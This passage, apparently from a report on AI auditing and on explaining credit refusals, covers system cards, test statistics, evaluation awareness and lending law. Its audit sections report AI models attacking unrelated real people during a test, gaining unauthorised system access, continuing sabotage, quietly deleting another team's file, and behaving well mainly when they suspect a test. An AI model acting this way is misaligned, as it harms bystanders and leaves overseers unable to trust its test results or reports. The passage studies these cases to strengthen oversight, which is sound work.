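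A long card can still leave out a lot. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores companies on 100 kinds of information they could publish. In the third edition, from December 2025, IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average across 13 companies was about 41. It was 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used and the effects of their models after release.

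The index gives companies points for publishing information, whatever that information shows, so a company would gain a point even for publishing an alarming safety result.

### The card for Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. They are the same model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos.

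In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the system card section by section. Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer systems or speed up AI research. It measured how the model handled harmful requests and how well it resisted prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Other tests covered cheating during training, impossible tasks, honesty and attempts to leave a sandbox (a closed environment for running software safely). Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and included outside results from AISI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

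In one biology exercise, experts used the model on demanding research tasks. Graders estimated that people without it would need 15 working days to reproduce the work, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic says in the card that the model "exhibits subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea is.

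The graders and participants were guessing what would have happened without the model, so a comparison group doing the same tasks without it would have provided stronger evidence. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees but objects that the company doesn't explain what result would have crossed it. A reader of the card can see the measurements but has no cut-off to compare them with, unlike the refused loan applicant, who could compare a score of 31% with a cut-off of 25%.

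Anthropic also decided that the model had not crossed a threshold for autonomy. Mowshowitz disputes this, citing METR's estimate that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. The company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results, so outsiders can dispute such a judgement only with public evidence.

In an April 2026 report on an earlier model, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that this standard of rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models". It rated the overall risk as "very low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, warned that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognise tests more often, than it believed. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the overall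 risk rating to "low".

The largest gap in developers' reports is information about training. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists what Anthropic kept secret about Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the number of parameters, the architecture, the training data and the training methods. Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in the training summary for version 5.2. Outsiders who don't know the training data can't easily tell whether a model solved a test problem or was trained on the answer.

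### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a tester runs a black-box model *n* times and sees no failures. If every run has the same independent chance *p* of failing, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

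| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 runs can therefore report a failure rate below 0.1% without knowing how the model works. The bound could still be wrong, because a model that fails exactly 0.1% of the time would pass all 3,000 runs about once in 20 attempts. A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the bound to 0.16%.

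The rule helps in interpreting reports of zero failures. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. Even 20 clean runs would be convincing evidence of improvement, because a model with a 48% failure rate would pass all 20 only about twice in a million attempts. The number of runs matters much more for the claim that the new model almost never fails this way. After 50 clean runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and after 500, as high as 0.6%.

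The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. AISI uses an automated monitor to detect cheating and treats the monitor's results as lower bounds, because it can miss cases. If a monitor catches 80% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper bound of 0.125% on the failure rate instead of 0.1%.

Repeating the same scenarios adds less evidence than testing new ones. A tester who runs 25 scenarios 120 times each completes 3,000 runs but covers only 25 situations. Even if no run fails, up to 11% of similar situations could still cause failures. This matters in practice because language models tend to fail the same few items repeatedly, as Kelly and colleagues found with easy questions.

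### Rare failures, new uses and new versions

Even if a test supports a failure rate below 0.1%, a model that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail almost 10,000 times a day. To support a rate below one in a million, the tester would need 3 million runs without a failure, and a person or program would have to check every output. This may be possible for software that either runs or crashes, but it is much harder for medical advice, which an expert has to judge.

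The bound also applies only to inputs like those in the test. The experimental model that wrote insecure code only when its instructions gave the year as 2024 would have passed any number of tests dated 2023, giving the tester false confidence. Similarly, completing 3,000 coding tasks without a failure provides no bound on how often the model would fail when a hospital uses it to summarise patients' notes.

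A failure rate averaged over ordinary users would not show the risk from users who look for inputs that cause failures. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In a November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model. If attempts succeeded independently at that rate, someone who made 1,000 would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

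New versions also limit how long test results remain valid. Anthropic released version 5 of Fable and Mythos in June 2026, version 5.1 in September and version 5.2 in November. Old tests are still a reasonable guide if a version has changed little, but nobody can interpret a large network well enough to confirm that. Strictly, the count of clean runs restarts at zero with each version. Developers can rerun automated tests easily, but outside testers need access and time for every release.

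### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three is valid only if a model behaves in a test as it does in use. AISI describes a key problem called evaluation awareness, in which models detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Car makers caused the same problem in emissions tests by programming engines to run more cleanly under test conditions, although a language model may learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

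In December 2026, AISI published the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese press report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

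A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. Anthropic's own figure for the same model comes closer to measuring whether it acts on it. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

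But cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is the figure an auditor needs most, because the awareness is a problem only if it changes behaviour. If a model always suspected a test and always behaved the same way, its test results would still predict what it does in use.

Suppose an auditor has 3,000 clean runs, and the model suspected a test in 96% of them. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the other 120 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't. The upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is then about 2.5%, instead of 0.1%. The evidence is weaker still if those 120 runs were mostly simple tasks with little opportunity to misbehave. The worst case may well be wrong, but an auditor who sees only clean outputs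 can't rule it out.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines a July 2026 incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no connection to the AISI cybersecurity test it was taking. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

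Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model's reasoning refers to a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad test result. Good behaviour deserves more caution, because a model might behave well only when its input suggests that it is being watched.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. More good results from the same test would not settle the question, because both explanations predict them.

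To make test scenarios more realistic, AISI built a tool that simulates the settings in which companies use models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage by four models working as simulated research assistants at an AI company, but the models could distinguish tests from real use. AISI also tested whether models would continue sabotage that had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. AISI warns that these results should be interpreted cautiously because models may recognise that they are being tested and because it covered a limited range of misbehaviour.

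Researchers with access to a model's internals can check more directly whether it behaves well only because it recognises a test. They can weaken the internal activity associated with recognising a test, then run the same scenarios again. If misbehaviour rises, the original results were too favourable. If it stays the same, the original results are easier to trust, although the researchers may have changed the wrong internal feature or disturbed something else. The model's written reasoning is a less reliable check because it often omits what influenced the model.

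### Comparing companies with the same test

Most public safety data about AI models come from the developers' own evaluations, as the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) points out. Each developer chooses its own tests, so models from different companies are hard to compare. Gray Swan runs the same tests on models from many developers. Its benchmark for reward hacking measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks.

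*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark with 25 scenarios in 11 software environments. Testers run each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report this. A test that checked only whether the space was free would have counted the task as a success.

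| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

OpenAI's own figure of 0% is consistent with Gray Swan's 0.8%, because OpenAI measured whether GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised target, while Gray Swan measured several kinds of cheating by a later model. Both figures suggest that OpenAI's recent models break the rules less often than many others. The outside test is mainly useful for its results on the other models in the table, since a company has little reason to advertise that one of its models cheats in most runs. The spread among Google's three models also shows that a developer's name is a poor guide to how an individual model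 behaves.

The averages can hide concentrated problems. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A business whose work resembled that scenario would face a much higher risk than the table suggests. The ranking may also partly reflect which models recognise the tests.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This also stops outsiders from checking whether the scenarios are fair and the scoring is right, so readers have to trust Gray Swan on those points, much as they trust developers. Having a second organisation examine the items in confidence would reduce this problem.

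### What an auditor is allowed to see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which gives an auditor information such as training records, code, internal test results and deployment plans. The auditor might also interview staff.

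| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Measure how often the model fails on chosen inputs | Whether clean results depend on the model recognising the test |
| Internals | Look for signs of test recognition, search more efficiently for harmful inputs, retrain the model to uncover hidden abilities | What the internal signals mean, and how the developer trained the model |
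| Documents and staff | Check training data, past incidents and whether the company followed its own procedures | Whether the records describe the model accurately, unless the auditor can also test it |

The levels complement each other, so an auditor with full access to documents but no access to the model is still in a weak position. METR's reviewers were close to that position when they assessed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they based their "relatively lightweight" review solely on the company's internal version of the report. They could judge whether its argument made sense but could not check the evidence behind it.

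Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers expect better terms in future, following Anthropic's later announcement about independent evaluators. The veto matters even though Anthropic did not use it, because the public would probably never have heard about a blocked review.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had more access to GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided versions of the model with some or all of its biological safeguards removed. With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening. The versions with full production safeguards refused all of them, so a tester with ordinary access would not have found the weakness. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI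 supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

This is good evidence that an outside test can improve a model before release. But the schedule left little time to fix any problem that would have required more than another round of training. SecureBio received access on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release.

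Having to give an outside evaluator complete records can lead a developer to find problems it had missed, even before the evaluator reads them. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company discovered a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity.

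Two proposals from 2026 would make deeper access routine. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited examination of particular systems to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A common scale would help readers distinguish METR's lightweight review from SecureBio's work on the model itself, since both might now be described as "independently tested". Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because models increasingly recognise tests, sometimes without mentioning this in their reasoning.

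### Security and trade secrets

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. A model's weights are files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring. As with fraud detectors, disclosure can also expose trade secrets and help people evade safeguards. These objections are strongest against publication and much weaker against giving access to a few vetted auditors.

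Casper and colleagues suggest technical, physical and legal protections. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and examine a model's internals on the company's premises or through a controlled interface that never releases the weights. Giving more people access still adds risk, because their accounts could be stolen or they could be bribed. These arrangements also cost money and take up the time of staff who know the system. A proportionate approach would give the deepest access to auditors of the models that could do the most harm.

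Confidentiality can also protect a company from embarrassment. If a contract lets the developer remove anything it considers sensitive, readers can't tell whether the missing text was a dangerous technical detail or a damaging finding. One remedy is for the auditor to state publicly how much the company removed and whether the removals changed the conclusions, as METR did in its statement about its review of Anthropic. A regulator could go further and read the full report.

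Secrecy also makes it harder to audit models that recognise tests. If developers keep their training data private, outsiders can't tell whether it included test scenarios or published discussions of them. Publishing more test material would add to the problem, since later models could learn from it. With confidential access to the training data, auditors could search it for their own tests without making the data or the tests public.

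### What the rules would require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

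SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Before the bill passed, legislators removed a proposed requirement to commission independent audits. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe the nature of the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer could therefore comply by reporting only its own tests, provided that it described them honestly.

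The law also lets the company decide whether to release a model. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity and released the model the same day OpenAI published the card. Such a rating commits the company to whatever safeguards its own framework requires at that level.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, goes further on outside testing. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet duties under the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards when they release it. They must also give independent external evaluators adequate access to assess the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified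 evaluators. The exception for a lack of evaluators is realistic but could become a convenient excuse, because the access companies grant affects how many evaluators gain experience.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined stricter legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The laws would require frontier developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside their companies, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

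| | SB 53 | EU code of practice | Amodei's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Voluntary, tied to binding law | Proposal |
| Developer's risk assessment | Required for large developers | Required for signatories' most capable models | Required |
| Outside testing | Disclosure of whether it happened | Required, with exceptions | Required |
| Evaluators based inside the company | No | No | Yes |

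Evaluators based inside a company could see training decisions and failed tests that never appear in a card. They might also come to depend on the company for information, office space and future work, so the legislation would have to specify who selects and pays them. New York's hiring law left both choices to the employer or the vendor. The proposed wait would give evaluators considerably more time than the 18 days SecureBio had between its first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and its final report. However, the wait would apply to work inside the company and would not by itself delay a public release.

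## Credit refusals: where reasons are owed even if the model is opaque

A lender in the United States must give a refused applicant specific reasons, however complex its model is. An audit report or a set of test results is not enough. European data protection law gives people a similar right when a computer makes the decision alone. Lenders with black-box models can use post-hoc methods to generate reasons, but two reasonable versions of the same method can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

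### What a US lender must tell a refused applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. Under the Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses credit must state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. This requirement also applies when a lender closes an account or refuses to raise a credit limit. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and wanted applicants to be able to correct mistakes and improve their credit.

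*Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretations of the regulation, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender may not leave out any of the principal reasons. If the age of the applicant's car was one of them, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. Telling applicants only that their score was too low is not enough. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

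The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that the Act and the regulation also do not clearly define a principal reason.

### Two circulars, now withdrawn

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (May 2022) applied these rules to black-box models. A lender may not use a complex model if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own methods is no defense. The bureau added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

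The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that a lender may not simply tick the closest reason on the checklist in the bureau's sample form. If a model refuses someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, not just "purchasing history".

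The bureau withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other documents, on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) reports that the bureau's notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The circulars were policy statements and created no legal duties of their own. The Act, the regulation and the official interpretations remain, and none of them exempts complex models. Lenders and applicants have lost the bureau's published view of how these rules apply to AI, including its warning about validation. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) advises lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in lawsuits, but courts do not have to follow those documents.

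### One refusal, two sets of reasons

The official interpretations accept more than one way to select reasons. If a score gives points for each factor, the lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, more points are better:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
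|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 45 | 65 |
| Use of credit cards | 30 | 48 | 50 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls furthest behind on card use (18 points, against 5 for payment history). Compared with all applicants, they fall furthest behind on payment history (25 points, against 20 for card use). The regulation allows either comparison. Many people who just pass also have late payments, so late payments stand out less in that group.

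A boosted-tree model, like Epic's second sepsis model, has no separate points for each factor, because the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Lenders can use Shapley values instead. The calculation starts from the record of an approved applicant, called the reference. It replaces the factors in that record with the refused applicant's, one at a time, and measures how much the score changes at each step. Because the order affects the result, it averages each factor's changes over every possible order.

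Suppose missed payments alone raise the reference's risk score by 8 points and heavy card use alone by 4, but both together raise it by 16. Missed payments add 8 points if they are counted first and 12 if they are counted second, for an average of 10. Card use adds 4 or 8, for an average of 6. The two averages add up to the full 16 points.

A factor contributes nothing if the applicant and the reference have the same value for it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) gives the example of a declined card applicant whose past-due accounts contributed nothing because they matched the reference's. The age of the applicant's credit accounted for 59.5% of the gap, and recent credit inquiries for about 31%. With a different reference, past-due accounts might have been among the reasons listed.

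In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) show how much this can matter. They trained a boosted-tree model on simulated credit records and had it refuse the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen at random or for their similarity to the applicant. One refused applicant had an account 90 or more days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 limit on revolving credit, such as credit cards.

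| | 50 random approved applicants | 50 most similar approved applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account 30 or more days past due | 54% | 100% |
| Average share of revolving limit used | 53% | 27% |
| Contribution of late payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of length of credit history | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Contribution of all other factors | −0.44 | +0.01 |
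| Total gap in risk | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The contributions are in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. A gap of 1.76 means the applicant's estimated odds of default are nearly six times those of a typical approved applicant in the comparison group. Both columns use the same model, applicant and score. The totals differ slightly because the two comparison groups have different average scores.

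A notice based on the random group would list late payments first and could add length of credit history. It would not mention revolving credit, because the applicant's use of it was average for that group. A notice based on similar people would list revolving credit first. The applicant cannot undo a late payment but may be able to pay off part of a card balance, so only the second notice suggests a step the applicant could take. Even this notice doesn't show whether a lower balance would be enough for approval, and the lender would have to rerun the model with a lower balance to find out.

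Length of credit history is a stranger reason, because the applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, much older than the average in either comparison group. This long history counted against the applicant because the researchers had designed their simulation so that newer credit files carried less risk when card use was high. A lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so it could give the reason on the notice as just "length of credit history", and the applicant would probably think the history was too short.

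Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large. Still, the choice of comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the simulation's true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. Choosing a different comparison group could therefore affect a lender's notices more than an expensive effort to make its model more accurate. The figures come from simulated data, so a real lender's could be higher or lower.

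Regulation B's interpretations also allow any method that produces results "substantially similar" to those of the two methods they describe. It is unclear whether a method that changes the leading reason for a third of applicants would qualify. Listing up to four reasons reduces the problem, because a factor that no longer ranks first may still be listed. It would not have helped this applicant, because revolving credit counted slightly in their favour in the random comparison.

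Retraining can change the reasons too. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) explains that when several factors carry overlapping information, retraining a boosted-tree model may shift importance from one to another. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), a study of credit card defaults in Taiwan, found that the strongest and weakest factors kept fairly stable rankings across models, while the rankings of those in the middle varied more. These middle factors may well fill the lower places on a notice.

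### Testing whether a reason is true

The 2022 circular called for lenders to validate their explanations, but there is no single accepted test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

Suppose a model refuses anyone who has recently missed a payment or is using over 90% of their card limit. An applicant has done both, but the notice lists only the missed payment. A sufficiency test keeps the listed factor, removes the rest and checks whether the model still refuses. The notice passes this test because the missed payment is enough for a refusal. A comprehensiveness test removes the listed factor and checks whether the refusal goes away. The notice fails this test because the applicant is still using over 90% of their limit. The comprehensiveness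 test is more useful to this applicant, who could make every future payment on time and still be refused. A notice listing both factors would pass both tests.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that how an explanation is tested should depend on its purpose. They examined a US bank's proposed procedure, which selects reasons by their average Shapley contribution, and found that the rules for credit notices justify some of its choices but leave others open. They also note that ambiguity can let companies choose explanations that are hard to contest. A lender could reduce this risk by fixing its comparison group in advance, recording it with each refusal and checking whether another reasonable group would produce a different main reason. If so, it could list both reasons.

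This ambiguity also arises in completely readable models, such as the points table above, which produces two different principal reasons. But a lender with a readable scorecard could show the applicant every line of it, and the applicant could see both gaps.

### The European right to an explanation

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation for certain high-risk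 systems.

The EU Court of Justice interpreted Article 15 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, yet the score it sent her indicated very good credit standing.

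An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency provided nothing more, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. That court's expert wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

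The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and complicated calculations do not excuse a company from the duty. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. A lender could give the self-employed designer the same kind of counterfactual by rerunning its model. The company would have to choose which data to change, but not a comparison group.

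Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy exempted it from disclosing more, and Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice rejected this blanket rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. In the Wisconsin sentencing case, by contrast, the judges never saw how COMPAS weighed its factors.

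An authority with the full information could also check the explanation against the real calculation, which CK could not do herself. But the process is slow. The judgment came more than five years after the 2019 ruling, and the case then had to return to Vienna. The right also covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, so a company can avoid it by having a person really make the final decision. The US duty applies to refusals by people as well.

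### How banks control models they do not fully understand

Banks also have financial reasons to control their models, since a bad one can approve loans that borrowers don't repay. On 17 April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026). They expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

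The guidance describes an inventory with enough information about each model for the bank to understand that model's risks. A bank would normally validate a model before using it, by examining its design and data and comparing its outputs with real outcomes. The people who challenge a model need relevant expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get changes made. The bank continues to monitor the model after launch. If a model predicts that 80 of 2,000 borrowers will default and 130 do, the bank should consider adjusting or rebuilding the model.

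The regulators consider complexity a source of risk but don't rule out black-box models. If reviewers can't easily assess the theory behind a model, they can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, the regulators recommend telling users about its limitations and restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. For example, a bank whose model was trained only on data from salaried employees could use it for salaried applicants and send the self-employed designer to a loan officer.

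Such a limit would also change the reasons the bank must give. Under Regulation B's interpretations, when a loan officer makes the decision, the reasons must be factors the officer reviewed. If an application gets a borderline score and an officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

Supervisors will not criticize banks solely for failing to follow the US guidance, although they can still act on legal violations and unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, but KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to request information about such models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

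The guidance also defines model risk in terms of financial harm. A bank could therefore test its default predictions thoroughly and never check whether its notices give the right reasons. A wrong reason mainly harms the applicant and may cost the bank nothing unless someone discovers it. To check the reasons too, a bank could add the method that selects them to its model inventory and validate it like any other model.

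Canada's Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect in May 2027. It covers federally regulated banks and insurers of all sizes and expressly includes AI and machine learning. Institutions will have to keep an inventory of their models, rate each model's risk and match the depth of independent review and monitoring to that rating. In July 2026, Friesen reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (2026) that institutions had less than a year to prepare to show how their AI makes decisions.

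### The lender owes the reasons, but the vendor has the evidence

Many lenders buy scores from outside companies. US regulators acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but still advise banks to understand how a purchased model works, validate it and monitor its results.

A vendor's reason codes are particularly difficult for a lender to check. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, comparing a refused applicant with one reference took 64 runs of the model, because each of six groups of factors could come from either record. Comparing the applicant with 50 references therefore took 3,200 runs. A lender that receives only one score per application cannot repeat this calculation and has to trust the vendor's reasons.

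Under US law, a lender that refuses an application partly because of a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of credit inquiries. According to the official interpretations, passing on these factors does not satisfy the lender's separate duty to give its own specific reasons for the refusal.

EU law can place the duty to explain on the company that produced the score, which is closer to the evidence. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. This is why CK could demand an explanation from Dun & Bradstreet, although it was the phone operator that had refused her. But a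 scoring agency may not know what cut-off its client applied or what other information the client used.

The records may also be incomplete. Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies using an outside AI service often log what goes in and out but not the model version, the settings or the thresholds. If the vendor has since updated the model, it may be impossible to tell which configuration produced the refusal. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish between correcting a harm and compensating for it. A lender can pay compensation on its own, but it may need the vendor's help to find and correct the error.

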